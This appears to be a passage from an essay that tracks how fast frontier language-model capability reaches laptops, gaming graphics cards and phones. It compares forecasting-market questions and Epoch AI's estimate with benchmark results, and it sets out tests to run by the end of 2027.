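Few old forecasts specify a device. The forecasting website Metaculus had two questions about open models as good as GPT-4: *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), with a deadline of January 2025, and *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, with a deadline of 2027. Both resolved yes, the first on 23 July 2024. The final forecasts were 99%, but forecasters could update them until the end, so they are little evidence of foresight. Neither question required the model to run at home. Willison ran what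 he called a GPT-4 class model on his laptop four and a half months after the first question resolved.

In August 2025 Epoch AI concluded that the most advanced AI abilities reach a single gaming graphics card in under a year. GPT-5, released that month, is a good test of this conclusion. Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5's medium setting on the Artificial Analysis index within about eight months. Qwen3.6 27B may have matched the highest setting in April 2026, and Qwen3.8 27B very probably did a year and a week after GPT-5's release. Epoch's conclusion therefore held for general test scores or missed by about a week, but it did not hold for factual recall, where Qwen3.5 27B did far worse than GPT-5.

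Osman says he predicted in December 2025 that one RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and that this came true by March. He names no benchmark. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in May the best open model for a 128 GB laptop scored 47 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, while Opus 4.5 had scored at least 48. By that measure, March was a few months too early, though Qwen3.8 27B probably matched Opus 4.5 in August on a much smaller card.

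The definition of a match can change the estimated date by more than a year. On Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, traders bet on *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?* To count, a model must match o3-mini on most benchmarks and write at least 2 tokens per second on a phone people can buy. During 2026, traders gave 2026 a 68% chance and 2025 a 13% chance.

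But Willison (2025) had already reported in October, in *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone*, that the company Nexa AI was running gpt-oss-20b on a Snapdragon phone with 16 GB of memory. One participant in the market argued that the model was roughly level with o3-mini. Another replied that Nexa's heavily compressed version probably shouldn't count until someone benchmarked it. If it counts, the lag was just over eight months. Otherwise, K2 Horizon 7B probably met the standard by the end of November 2026, after at most 22 months, and the traders picked the right year.

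A prediction market on very small models is a reason to distrust the densing law for phones. The threshold in Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* is 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond, and in September 2025 traders expected the smallest qualifying model to be 1.83 GB. Phi-3-mini took up 1.8 GB in April 2024 and was only one point short on MMLU. If model size halved every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, a model of its quality should have shrunk to roughly 30 MB by the end of 2025.

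No model near that size is known to have passed either test. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which needs about 1 GB at 4 bits, narrowly missed with a score of 33.8 on GPQA Diamond. Halving a model's size without losing capability seems to get harder when the model is already small.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

By 31 December 2027, Fable 5 will be almost 19 months old. A fair test would run a downloadable model on one 32 GB graphics card, compressed to fit with room for about 100,000 tokens of text. It would compare that compressed copy with Fable 5 on the same version of a broad index, a private benchmark and long tasks.

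If such a model equals Fable 5 on all three, the fast view is right. If no model of that size has matched even Fable 5's score on the broad index, the slow view is right, because the lag would be well above the 8 to 12 months seen on the ECI since mid-2025. A small model that matches the index score but fails at long tasks would confirm that test scores reach home hardware quickly, but not that people can run "Fable 5-class intelligence" there. Jin's prediction should also be tested separately on a PC with plenty of main memory, since a model could run there without fitting on the card.

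For image models, Manifold's *Open "Nano Banana Pro"‑Level Model on a Gaming GPU by 2028?* gives a 48% chance that a consumer graphics card will run an open model comparable to Google's image generator before 2028. Trading is too thin for the number to mean much, but the rules are a useful example because one good benchmark score isn't enough. A model has to meet every basic condition and pass at least three of five tests of ability.

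The 128 GB laptop offers the clearest test of the halving time. It should run a model as good as Kimi K3 by October 2027 if the halving time is 3.5 months, but not until December 2028 if it is 7 months.
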